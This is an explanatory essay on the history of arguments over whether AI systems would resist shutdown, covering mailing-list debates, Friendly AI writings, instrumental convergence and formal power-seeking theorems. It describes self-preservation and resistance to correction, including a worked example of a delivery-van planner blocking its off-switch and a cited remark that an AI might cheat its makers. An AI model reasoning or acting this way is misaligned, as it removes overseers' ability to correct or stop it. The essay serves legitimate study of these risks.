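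To clarify the term, Bostrom described RatioBot, a robot that lives on a computer screen. RatioBot has a list that assigns a number to every possible state of the screen, and a module that simulates every sequence of ten moves. It carries out the sequence that leads to the state with the highest number. With four possible moves at each step, it would have to simulate 4^10, or 1,048,576, sequences. RatioBotII saves work with another module that looks further ahead and sets subgoals. It can change its subgoals whenever it finds a better route, but the list, which holds its fundamental values, stays the same. Yudkowsky objected that the human mind does not work that way, and Bostrom agreed.

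They also disagreed about who would build a dangerous AI. "Who'd be dumb enough to create an AI wanting to survive and reproduce", Yudkowsky asked. Bostrom suspected that many people would. Even if nobody did, he wrote, such a mindset could evolve among AIs that passed on varying traits. A few days earlier he had mentioned selection in the other direction, since customers would not buy nasty robots. Bostrom's answer to Yudkowsky shows a weakness in step 3 of the analogy, because if an AI wants only what its makers give it, its safety depends on who the makers are.

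Yudkowsky ended by predicting that AIs would change their values whatever anyone did to prevent it. Bostrom considered this an open question, and thought the mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate people could probably be avoided with enough care.

### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

In September 2000 a list member using the name Zero Powers asked why a superintelligence would want to be friendly to people. Another member, xgl, quoted the opening message, in which Zero Powers did not expect malice but could not see why such a mind would care about "our puny, little problems".

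Yudkowsky answered that Zero Powers would feel this way as an evolved human. He argued that if all supergoals (the things a system pursues for their own sake) are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do as people ask "for lack of anything better to do". This claim goes further than the calculator analogy, which implies only that a machine will not resist. Lacking a reason to refuse a request does not give a machine a reason to carry it out. A calculator responds to its keys because somebody wired them to the circuit, and somebody would also have to design an AI to act on people's wishes.

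Two days later Yudkowsky made the same point in reply to Jon Reeves, who had asked why an AI would want to be *un*friendly when exterminating billions of people would take so much time and energy. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would have no such motive, but he did not think this made it safe, because it might see no particular difference between humans and other matter and "use us for spare parts". If an AI had friendliness as a supergoal, he said, that would be "Because the programming team put it there."

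Zero Powers expected self-interest to come with sentience, and asked whether a sentient AI wouldn't question the fairness of taking orders from ignorant humans and read Ayn Rand, the novelist who made a philosophy of self-interest. xgl replied that self-interest is "an evolved adaptation" and that to such a mind "all that matters is the goal". Zero Powers answered that friendship and reciprocation evolved too, and asked why engineers should be able to copy those without their opposites. Yudkowsky denied that the AI would reciprocate anything. He said programmers had to be friendly because friendly programmers would tell the AI the truth, which it needed to carry out their initial suggestions.

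The AI might still discard those suggestions. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have no reason to abandon them if there was no objective morality, but that if there was one, they "will get junked anyway". Zero Powers quoted the remark and asked whether Yudkowsky was conceding that there would be little assurance of a friendly AI. The remark did imply this, unless objective morality happened to favour people.

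Zero Powers made a better argument on 2 October that did not depend on sentience. Yudkowsky had told a member called Emlyn that an AI would need curiosity to learn, and would need to learn in order to manipulate reality efficiently and so be "more efficiently Friendly". Zero Powers quoted this and pointed out that the same abilities would make an AI more efficiently unfriendly. An AI might therefore pursue knowledge and power over its surroundings whatever its final goal was, and an observer could not tell from that pursuit whether the goal was good.

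### The $5 calculator

In a post to the thread on 25 September, Franklin Wayne Poley used a calculator comparison to give advice on public relations. J. R. Molloy had recommended that Extropians not try to convince the public that artificial life was coming, since people who thought it impossible would not interfere. Samantha Atkins objected that this meant keeping the masses ignorant and would backfire. Poley quoted both of them and thought it depended on how one approached the public. He argued that a $5 calculator already beats people at arithmetic and threatens nobody, so most people would welcome AI if somebody explained it in those terms. However, he noticed a limit to the comparison in the same paragraph, where he predicted that the public would want to know how builders would control an AI with "mobility and autonomy and genetic algorithms", none of which a calculator has.

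Molloy replied that nobody was asking why a calculator would want to be friendly, because the question concerned AI "of the human-competitive kind". This is the standard objection to the analogy, but Molloy did not press it. In the same message, Molloy called Poley's comments "reasonable and plausible" and suggested that most people might welcome AI as another labour-saving appliance.

Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, had apparently argued in a 1997 book that less intelligent beings would not go on governing more intelligent ones. (Poley's message reverses the two.) Poley objected that "intelligence is not motivation" and wrote that he did not care how complex a machine was so long as it stayed under control. In another message that evening, he asked AI builders to describe their machines as plainly as one can describe a crane, a backhoe or a nuclear power plant. A nuclear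 plant has no goals either, but nobody concludes from this that it is safe. Two hours later, Poley wrote that a military AI race could be a "nightmare".

Early that day, Eugene Leitl had used much the same premise, that intelligence is not motivation, for the opposite purpose. The premise implies that a cleverer machine need not want power, but also that it need not be kind. Molloy had claimed that AIs would be friendly because it was "the intelligent way to go". Leitl replied that humans are intelligent and are also the planet's biggest predators, because intelligence lets them pursue their agenda on a grander scale.

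Poley and Leitl disagreed more directly about the maxim that computers do only what people program them to do. Poley had written that a machine "will act according to its programming". Quoting him on 28 September, Leitl answered that people also act according to their programming, and asked whether Poley could rule out a single action from that fact. All matter obeys Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, but the equation is little help in modelling an animal cell. Leitl thought the maxim was likewise true of a complex adaptive AI but little help in predicting what it would do.

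The next day, replying to Molloy's joking version of the maxim, Leitl went further and argued that nobody can prove where such a system will end up without following it through every state on the way. That is too strong as a general rule. Engineers can prove that an adding circuit works without trying every sum, because they understand how its parts produce the result. Knowing whether a machine will resist shutdown also requires predicting only one thing about it. But the proof has to come from knowledge of the particular machine, which the maxim doesn't provide. Molloy just repeated that the AI must conform to its program.

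Poley and Leitl disagreed less than this suggests. Poley had added that AI machines "can get out of control just as any other machines can", especially if people gave them a lot of autonomy and programs that evolved. Leitl replied, "Then we agree". He was not worried about a self-driving car, which he thought needed no more than a bee's brain, but he called anything much smarter and open-ended "asking for trouble".

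### Minsky's example

That October Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, named Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as someone who was thinking about friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied on 24 October that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far". Yudkowsky recalled Minsky saying roughly that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, "might wipe us all out to prevent us from interfering".

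The AI in Minsky's example is working on a mathematical problem and predicts that people might stop it, most obviously by switching it off. It has no fear of death or dislike of people. Of everything in these exchanges, this example comes closest to explaining why a planner might resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

Yudkowsky dismissed the scenario of an AI killing everyone to protect a proof as a case of "subgoal-stomping-on-a-supergoal", meaning that the AI sacrifices its ultimate goal for something it wanted only as a means. Suppose an AI values human welfare at 100 and a proof at 1, purely because people would like to have the proof. If it killed everyone to protect the proof, it would lose the 100 and also the 1, since nobody would be left to want the proof. An AI that reasoned correctly would not do this. But this argument works only if human welfare is the AI's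 supergoal. If its makers ask for a proof and give it no other goal, the proof is the supergoal, and killing everyone to protect it would not sacrifice any higher goal.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, gave a second account of the gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, where both men had spoken. In this version the problem is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the AI converts the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged for computing. Yudkowsky began to explain that, under most definitions of Friendliness, this too would be a subgoal stomping on a supergoal. Minsky interrupted to say that he did not believe anyone could give a real definition of Friendliness. Then, by Yudkowsky's account, Minsky asked for someone to get him away from the microphone. They never discussed the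 definition, which was what they disagreed about. If nobody can define Friendliness, engineers cannot make it the supergoal, and Yudkowsky's answer fails.

People who know the later debate might expect the reverse of these positions. Minsky, the established academic, described an AI that kills people as a means to a harmless end, and Yudkowsky, whose institute later became known for such warnings, thought Minsky was stuck on a beginner's problem. Bostrom, who published a book about the dangers of superintelligence in 2014, was more confident than Yudkowsky in 1999 that an AI would keep the values its makers gave it. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky treated the "Subgoal Stomp" as a failure that designers must guard against. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves.

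## How did the Friendly AI writings of 2001 to 2005 separate tools from minds?

In 2001 the Singularity Institute published two accounts of how to build an AI whose actions would benefit people. A short article, *What is Friendly AI?*, appeared on KurzweilAI.net on 3 May, and the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June. Both accept, as the calculator analogy implies, that a machine will not come to resent its orders unless somebody builds in whatever produces resentment, but they deny that an advanced AI would therefore behave like an appliance.

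### Two mistaken comparisons

One mistake, according to the article, is to expect an AI to behave like a human. Human motives depend on machinery that took millions of years to evolve and won't appear in source code by itself. Assuming that an AI will have human vices leads people to guard against the wrong malfunctions, and they fail to build in virtues that they assume it will already have.

The other mistake, which the article calls "even worse", is to expect an AI to behave like a program such as Windows 98. A toaster does not know that it is a toaster, and will burn bread as readily as toast it. A true AI could read its own source code, and so might know more about its workings than people know about theirs.

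The calculator analogy avoids the first mistake but could be accused of making the second. The article also describes an error close to the analogy's conclusion, which is to think that an AI's makers can give it any goals they like and walk away because nothing in it will resist. It replies that "building a mind is not like building a tool". The user of a tool decides what to do with it, whereas a mind can have its own sense of purpose and start actions to achieve it.

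The institute did not think anybody had built such a mind. The article states that all the AIs of 2001 were tools, which made no independent decisions that could harm or benefit people. A defender of the analogy could agree with this, so the disagreement was entirely about future machines. The institute believed people could create true AI within ten years, though it admitted this was not a cautious forecast.

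### How a tool and a mind take a correction

The article uses the colour of the sky to explain the difference. A tool-level AI stores the fact that the sky is blue, with no record of where that fact came from. To change it, the programmers edit the stored value, perhaps while the AI is off.

A mind-level AI treats the typed words "the sky is blue" as something it has observed. It gives the claim a probability based on how likely the programmer is to know the sky's colour. If the programmer says the next day that the sky is purple at night, the AI revises its belief. To do this for the right reasons, it has to understand that programmers can notice their own mistakes, and that it believed the sky was blue only because one of them said so.

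According to the article, any AI capable of harming people would have to be able to correct its beliefs about facts, because it couldn't accomplish much in the world otherwise. But it would correct its goals in the same way only if its designers had made it treat a goal as something that could be mistaken.

### The AI that paints cars green

Suppose a car factory has an AI with one absolute supergoal, to paint cars green, and the managers decide they want red cars instead. The article specifies that this is a true AI that can modify itself. The AI predicts that its future self will paint cars green if its goal stays the same and red if the programmers change it. It judges both futures by its current goal, so it ranks the change as worse and tries to prevent it, even if it doesn't enjoy the colour green or dislike taking orders.

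Yudkowsky gives a more general version in *Creating Friendly AI*. An AI has three supergoals, and its programmers want to remove the third. Its future self will pursue all three if it stops them but only two if it lets them, so it stops them if it can. The article notes that an immature AI would probably not succeed.

The AI in this example resists having its goal changed, which is different from resisting being switched off. If the factory turned it off every night and restarted it unchanged every morning, it would lose only the cars it could have painted overnight. If the programmers rewrote its goal while it was running, it would stop painting cars green without ever being switched off. The example therefore isn't a direct counterexample to the claim that an AI will let people switch it off. However, programmers often stop a system to change it, and an AI that expected to be restarted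 with the goal of painting cars red would have the same reason to resist being switched off as it has to resist the change itself.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky allows that an AI might do better to change its goals if its makers will otherwise destroy it. He adds that the AI would do better still to cheat, if it thought it could get away with it.

### Goals that can be wrong

The proposed remedy was to make supergoals *probabilistic*. The car-painting AI would treat green as its best current guess about what its programmers want, and an instruction to paint cars red would be evidence that the guess was wrong. It would have a reason to listen to the programmers, since ignoring them would make it more likely to paint cars the wrong colour.

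*Creating Friendly AI* gives a numerical example. An AI is 90% confident that an action is Friendly, meaning good for people, and waits to see whether a programmer comments. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds, divided as follows.

| | Programmer calls it Friendly | Programmer calls it unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| The action is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

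If the programmer calls the action Friendly, only the first column remains possible, and the AI's confidence rises to 72,000 ÷ 72,100, or 99.86%. If the programmer calls it unFriendly, confidence falls to 9 ÷ 9,009, or about 0.1%, so one sentence from the programmer is enough to overturn a confident belief. If the programmer says nothing, confidence rises slightly from its starting level, to 17,991 ÷ 18,891, or 95.24%, because this programmer is more likely to comment on a harmful action than on a harmless one.

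According to the article, this design would take little effort compared with building a working goal system, but the designers would have to include it early. An AI with absolute goals would resist a later change to probabilistic ones for the same reason it resisted red paint. The article compares this to the Y2K bug, which was trivial to avoid in advance and expensive to fix afterwards.

Yudkowsky thought probabilities alone were not enough, because if an AI merely has adjustable numbers attached to its goals, whatever adjusts the numbers becomes its real goal. He illustrated a similar failure with an imaginary conversation in which a programmer patches an AI so that its goal is for him to be satisfied with its goal system. The AI then offers to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied with anything.

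The AI in the table listens because it learns something new from the programmer's words, but this reason weakens as AIs become very capable. Yudkowsky used the term *Bayesian Boundary* for the point at which an AI understands its programmers so well that it can predict everything they would say, so hearing them say it adds almost no information. He hoped that such an AI would act on what the programmers would have said for good reasons, but this depends on its already having roughly the right goals. An AI with the wrong goals could predict the programmers' objections perfectly and have no reason to act on them.

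### Would a real AI need goals?

Yudkowsky claimed that any real-world AI would use goal-oriented cognition. The claim was meant to rule out a defence of the analogy that avoids these problems by giving the AI no supergoal. He considered one alternative, an AI that always chooses the option that comes first in alphabetical order. A delivery van that chose roads this way would turn into Acacia Avenue at one junction and Back Lane at the next, whatever the address on the parcel, and its actions would cancel each other out. If the AI could also rewrite its own code, Yudkowsky expected it to destroy its own mind or stop with a string of error messages.

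He did not value goals for their own sake. If alphabetical order produced reliably Friendly behaviour, he wrote, it would be an "entirely acceptable decision system". But as far as anyone knew, a mind could behave coherently only by modelling the world and the results of its actions.

This is good evidence that a capable system needs some way of ranking its options, but it does not show that an AI must have a lasting goal of its own. The alphabetical AI is an easy case to argue against. A thermostat behaves coherently without predicting anything, and a route planner can rank roads by a destination that it drops when the journey ends. Whether an AI must have a lasting goal later became a central question in the dispute over AIs that only answer questions.

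Yudkowsky accepts part of the calculator analogy in the book's FAQ. One question asks whether AIs will decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's, and he answers, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?" This fits the view Rob Harris held in 1998. But another answer begins "A Friendly AI isn't a tool" and explains that such an AI would be independent of its programmers. It would refuse any request from them that it would refuse from other people. Yudkowsky wanted a mind with the moral understanding of Martin Luther King, not "some lumbering robot" that took orders. He therefore accepted that an AI's goals have to come from somewhere, but he wanted its makers to supply goals that would sometimes lead it to disobey them.

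Yudkowsky also thought that people who treated an AI as a tool would give it goals badly. Someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wants somebody to read it, and would not kill six billion people to get it. If that person makes the proof the AI's only supergoal, the goal leaves out both conditions. *Creating Friendly AI* concedes that Minsky's disaster could then happen without any error in the AI's reasoning, though Yudkowsky thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead anyone to set such a supergoal.

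Bostrom (2003) made a similar distinction in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a general superintelligence could make plans and act on its own initiative, so it would not be just another tool that adds a little to what people can do. He accepted that a system able to think only about a narrow range of problems might remain a tool. He also warned against assuming that a superintelligence would have human motives. Its highest goal could be to serve people, and it might have no wish to be free. But its only goal could equally be to make paperclips, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom's paperclip maker is like the green-car AI but far more powerful, so people would have much less chance of overruling it.

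### Why not just pull the plug?

According to *Creating Friendly AI*, a cautious forecaster can assume that "someone can always pull the plug on the first version if something goes wrong", but a cautious designer has to assume that the first version must reach superhuman intelligence without making an irreversible error. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a toll bridge. It is cautious to assume half the forecast traffic when estimating revenue, but ten times as much, mostly fifteen-ton trucks, when deciding how strong to make the bridge.

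His refusal to rely on unplugging the AI was therefore partly a safety margin. But he also thought the most likely course was a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks or hours, leaving people little time to notice a problem and unplug it.

The book also explains why an AI might try to avoid being shut down. Yudkowsky called a subgoal *convergent* if systems with many different supergoals would adopt it, and gave survival as an example. A typical goal system favours a future that contains some effective entity with the same goals, and the simplest way to ensure this is for the AI itself to survive. But he wrote that another entity with the same goals would do just as well, even one from the star Aldebaran. On this account, an AI would have little reason to resist shutdown if an equally capable copy were about to take over its work.

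Yudkowsky also listed exceptions. An AI has no use for survival if its goal is to bring about its own termination, or once it has completed a goal that can be achieved once and for all. In general, a subgoal cannot override the supergoal it serves, so a Friendly AI would give up survival when that was the Friendly thing to do. He concluded that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem", but this assumes that designers have already made the AI Friendly. If they have failed, then by the same reasoning it will usually try to survive.

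In a footnote, Yudkowsky considered what would happen to an AI that had completed its only goal, so that every possible action had a desirability of zero. He thought it would most likely become inactive, lock on to a leftover subgoal, or act at random. If the AI were like a calculator, it would become inactive. But a planner, unlike a calculator, has other parts that might keep running, such as stored plans and rules for breaking ties.

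### A shutdown the AI agrees to

Programmers cannot depend on a safeguard if the AI can rewrite its own code and regards the safeguard as a mistake. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI would have to consent to its safeguards, and called this agreement *unity of will*. He thought an AI could reach it more easily than a person could, because it would have no instinct to favour itself. Such an AI would advise programmers to take precautions with another new and untested AI, so it should give the same advice about itself.

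The reasoning is similar to the reasoning for buying insurance. Suppose a safeguard reduces value by 1 unit if the AI is Friendly and saves 1,000 units if it is not. The safeguard is worth having if the chance that the AI is unFriendly is more than 1 in 1,001. A young AI that cared about people and was honest about its own chance of being faulty should therefore want the safeguard.

Yudkowsky applied this to an automatic shutdown. In his example, a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. If it makes 50,000 in 24 hours, a counter alerts the programmers, saves the program and shuts it down. The program checks the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a lot in an hour. For a somewhat more advanced AI, he proposed that the AI itself would choose to stop improving at 50,000 and to shut down at 51,000. If it reached 51,050, separate code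 would shut it down.

He did not expect the simple counter to work indefinitely. A capable AI might notice that something had shut it down for eight hours and judge this to be bad. A less capable one might delete the counter, "innocently thinking that it was a bug in the code". It would then be resisting shutdown in the broad sense, but without any preference for staying on. The calculator analogy does not cover this possibility because a calculator cannot edit itself.

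### Objections on the mailing lists

These distinctions did not catch on quickly. In February 2002 John Clark argued on the Extropians list that an AI able to improve itself could also destroy itself, so it would need a built-in feeling that some outcomes were good and others bad, and would take a strong interest in its own survival. Yudkowsky quoted this and complained that nobody in the discussion was separating supergoals from subgoals and that people were "asking the same questions they were asking in 1999". Eugene Leitl replied that few people outside their circle had heard of Friendly AI and that he considered Friendliness "a mythical property".

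Clark argued that the goal hierarchy would not matter unless the AI felt that existing was "intrinsically" more desirable than oblivion. Yudkowsky fairly questioned the word "intrinsically", because an AI that needs to exist to achieve something already has a reason not to destroy itself. Both expected most self-improving AIs to favour staying in existence. They disagreed about whether an AI would give up its existence when its other goals required it, which is what matters when someone wants to switch it off.

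Zero Powers, who had started the thread, replied that the distinction did not solve the problem. He assumed that an AI would be curious, generally intelligent and aware of its own place in the world, and claimed that these traits conflicted with Friendliness. He offered to explain the conflict in detail if Yudkowsky could not see it. His message lists conditions under which an AI might question its goals but does not explain why the AI would reject them.

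The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made more detailed criticisms in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He argued that the institute had ignored politics, and that unless a public movement secured regulation, corporations would build AIs that valued profit and governments would build AIs that valued military power. He also complained that the institute had not rigorously defined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". Finally, he argued that because only a superintelligence could work out the book's full definition of Friendliness, programmers would be free to choose the AI's values until then.

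Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard was assuming an AI is simply a powerful tool that helps its users reach their short-term goals. He thought this assumption was itself dangerous, because people who believe that "AIs just do what they're told" will think the main issue is who gets to tell them. If nobody knows how to give an advanced AI the goals they intend, he argued, whoever wins control of it will die along with everyone else. He conceded that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete" and lacked a full specification of how to teach an AI to be Friendly. He also accepted something close to a tool for the early stages, saying that he would trust a programmer more than an immature Friendly AI, which "might as well do what the programmer says" if it had to act in the world at all.

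Hibbard denied holding several views that Yudkowsky had attributed to him, including that the goals were short-term and that safe AI would be easy to build. He thought of an AI as a process that has values and uses a model of the world to learn which actions satisfy them, which makes it an agent. He proposed giving an AI simple measures of human happiness as its initial values, which learning would turn into something richer, as a baby's response to warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He wanted safety to come from these values, while Yudkowsky also wanted to shape how the AI reasoned about its goals.

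Their argument about politics depends on how far AIs remain tools. If AIs obey their owners, the main danger is what those owners want, as Hibbard feared, but if AIs don't obey, even well-meaning owners are dangerous. Yudkowsky accepted that owners' aims might be a problem with programs that could not rapidly improve themselves, but he called this "ordinary politics" and said such programs were not the kind of AI he worried about.

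Yudkowsky later objected that an AI taught to value happy faces might fill the galaxy with tiny smileys. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that this assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. The later essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* describes this reaction as probably the majority view among lay people. But an AI could tell the two apart and still rank its options by the number of smileys. *What is Friendly AI?* had already drawn this distinction between being able to learn what people meant and having a reason to act on it. Hibbard's reply is stronger if the AI's values keep changing as it learns, as he had proposed.

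In August 2005 members of the SL4 list debated whether an AI would keep the motives its makers gave it. Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, assumed that an AI would need a motivational system separate from its intelligence. Its default motive would be curiosity, because without curiosity the AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles". This agrees with the calculator analogy that an AI with no motives would be harmless, but implies that it would also be useless.

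Richard Loosemore also argued that an AI that understood its own motives could override them. He gave the example of his own anger, saying that he sometimes shouted at his son under stress, regretted it, and would permanently switch off his anger if he could. He attributed this wish to self-knowledge rather than to a further motive. An AI that found only curiosity in its design could likewise choose what to enjoy. Loosemore thought it would lean towards compassion, because it would recognise that other choices might lead it to destroy all sentient life.

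Brian Atkins had already asked where the software of an AI that only wanted paperclips would make the decision to override that goal. Loosemore's example of a father who regrets shouting does not answer this question, because the father presumably regrets it out of concern for his son. An AI with no such concern might understand its motives completely and leave them unchanged. But if Loosemore was right, an AI's goals would not be limited to those its makers had given it, so leaving out dangerous goals would not guarantee that it never acquired any.

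Loosemore returned to the subject in October and dismissed the idea of proving how an AI would behave, saying that "Proofs are for mathematicians". Michael Wilson replied that AIs whose behaviour people could formally verify would resemble software more than living things. An AI might therefore be a mind in the institute's sense and still be predictable in some of the ways people expect of machines, but only if its designers had built it to be.

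### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky later decided that even in 2001 he had not fully understood the problem. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls that in 1997 he thought any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. His doubts began in 2000, when it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably want to stay alive even then. At first he saw this as a small gap in an otherwise perfect theory, but to fill it he had to work out for the first time how programmers could put a morality into an AI.

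Yudkowsky (2008) describes the larger change in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. While writing a science-fiction story, he invented an unintelligent physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen, and therefore the earlier events that led to it. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three were what he called *optimization processes*, which squeeze the future "into a narrow region of the possible". He had been thinking of a goal as belonging to an agent that wants things and might realise that its goal was mistaken, but a process that simply steers towards an outcome need never realise this.

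This made the contrast between tools and minds less important to him, because a process could steer the world towards a disastrous result without being anything people would recognise as a mind. A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and gave the example of a program that outputs A, then B, then starts again. Another commenter replied that the program could be maximising the number of alternations. Roko answered that, on this reading, every agent trivially maximises something. The objection is a good one, since we cannot use a description that fits everything to predict which systems will resist being switched off. To predict that, it matters whether a system predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them, which Roko's program does not do.

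Yudkowsky also looked back at his old design for an AI that would work out its goal for itself, and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as the design made sense at all, the AI would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose equipment, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Even without a fixed goal, it would still have been a planner, and a planner that does not yet know its goal can keep collecting whatever is useful for almost any goal.

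## Why might a planning system avoid being switched off when a calculator does not?

A planner can have a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can finish most tasks only while it is running. Steve Omohundro made this argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. In "AGI-08 Talk" (2009), he predicted that unless somebody designed the robot very carefully, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

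A robot that ranks its actions by how much chess they lead to will rank any action that lets somebody turn it off very low, because it can't play chess while it is off. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) considered the roboticist's usual reassurance, "We can always unplug it!" If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because its score counts only chess games and includes no penalty for murder. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives a shorter version of the argument, which Omohundro reported that a nine-year-old nephew understood easily.

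Deep Blue never tried to avoid being switched off, because it represented only the chessboard. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project in Utrecht, makes the same point about chess programs in general, and adds that more computing power would not take them outside the moves their programmers defined. The post accepts that a program with more options might behave as Omohundro feared, but argues that this should not be surprising. Its example is a military drone, able to identify and kill people, that is taught chess and kills its opponent.

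Ordinary chess programs model only a chessboard, which is a good reason to doubt the claim that they are dangerous. This objection doesn't cover software agents, which model far more.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some means are useful for so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom named this the *instrumental convergence thesis*, and it is much like Yudkowsky's idea of convergent subgoals. Self-preservation is one of these *instrumental goals* if the agent's final goal extends into the future and the agent could help achieve it by continuing to exist. The same reasoning applies to Minsky's AI that kills people to protect a proof.

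Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word wrongly suggested an inner urge. People with very different aims all file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### A van with ten parcels

Suppose the delivery van's planner scores each plan by the number of parcels it expects to deliver. If the van stays on all day, it will deliver 10. The planner predicts a 20% chance that somebody at the depot will switch the van off after it has delivered four. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver

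0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 parcels.

It could also block the switch, perhaps by locking its own control panel, at a cost in time of half a parcel. It would then expect to deliver 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so it blocks the switch. More generally, the gain from blocking is

chance of shutdown × parcels lost − cost of blocking = 0.2 × 6 − 0.5 = 0.7.

The planner will therefore block the switch whenever doing so costs less than 1.2 parcels.

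The planner's score counts only parcels, not its own survival, but it still has a reason to block the switch because three conditions hold. It has a model of the switch, so it can predict a shutdown and what would follow. It can take an action that affects the switch. Its score also depends on events after the shutdown would happen. Removing any one of these conditions would remove the reason to block the switch, but leaving out a wish to survive removes none of them. A calculator lacks all three, and Deep Blue lacked the first two.

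A planner with all three ingredients still won't always resist being switched off. The table shows how its choice changes if we alter one detail at a time.

| Situation | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it blocks the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.8 | 9.5 | Block |
| The chance of shutdown is only 2% | 9.88 | 9.5 | Leave alone |
| Another van would deliver the remaining parcels | 10 | 9.5 | Leave alone |
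| Only the first four parcels count | 4 | 3.5 | Leave alone |
| The planner loses 2 points for blocking the switch | 8.8 | 7.5 | Leave alone |

The length of the task also matters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival would help a coffee-fetching machine only until it had fetched the coffee, but that broader goals create similar incentives over much longer periods. If the van's planner counted every parcel for the next ten years, and estimated a 1% chance of a shutdown that would lose 20,000 of them, it would give up as many as 200 parcels to prevent it.

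### What the theorems prove

The parcel example covers one goal in one situation, and several researchers have tried to prove something more general. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled an agent in a universe divided into separate regions, where some actions produce resources that the agent can use elsewhere. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region but could gain resources there without any lasting loss, and those resources would let it do better in the other regions than it could with no outside help. They proved that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region.

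In one toy example, an agent wants to turn 0s into 1s. Each change uses a unit of energy, which the agent gets by permanently scrambling a 0 or a 1. As long as there are enough 0s left to change elsewhere, it scrambles all the digits, or all but one, in any region it does not care about. The agent's indifference to a region would therefore not protect people who lived there.

This theorem is about resources, not shutdown. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in that universe can switch it off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing the agent's death by letting certain events remove all its useful actions, but they call such devices "somewhat ad hoc".

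*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals with shutdown directly, using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

Suppose an agent can go to any of four states and stay there for good, and one of these is being switched off. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, and the off state gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will stay on. If there were 1,000 other states, the off state would get the highest reward in only one of every 1,001 arrangements. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind and illustrated it with the video game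 Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies if it goes left but can reach thousands of other outcomes if it goes elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though most of them look nothing like the game's scoring system.

The proof by Turner and colleagues doesn't assume that the agent fears death, so expecting it to resist shutdown doesn't depend on anthropomorphism. But the proof does assume that the agent can see everything relevant in its environment, chooses optimally and gives the distant future as much weight as the present. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no tendency to avoid shutdown if every state's reward comes from the same random process. The proof also applies to "most" reward functions only in the sense of most ways to shuffle rewards among states. Designers don't choose rewards this way, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers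 usually try to specify good ones.

Theorems like these depend on fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used a more general model and found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. Survival counts as a kind of power, since an agent that no longer exists can achieve nothing. But Tarsney also proved that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For instance, we may not know whether money or computing power would help an unknown agent more. The claim about power is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power.

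### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that we can infer much about survival from instrumental convergence. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants that it has desires, which we can treat as randomly selected from all possible desires. Even then, Gallow concludes, we should not think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival.

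Part of the objection to Bostrom's thesis is that an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. The parcel example allows for this. Preventing the shutdown would gain the van 1.2 parcels, but if the steps needed to prevent it would lose 1.5, the planner will leave the switch alone.

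Gallow also shows that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. If Sia wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. If Sia wants only to die, it will take the first opportunity to do so.

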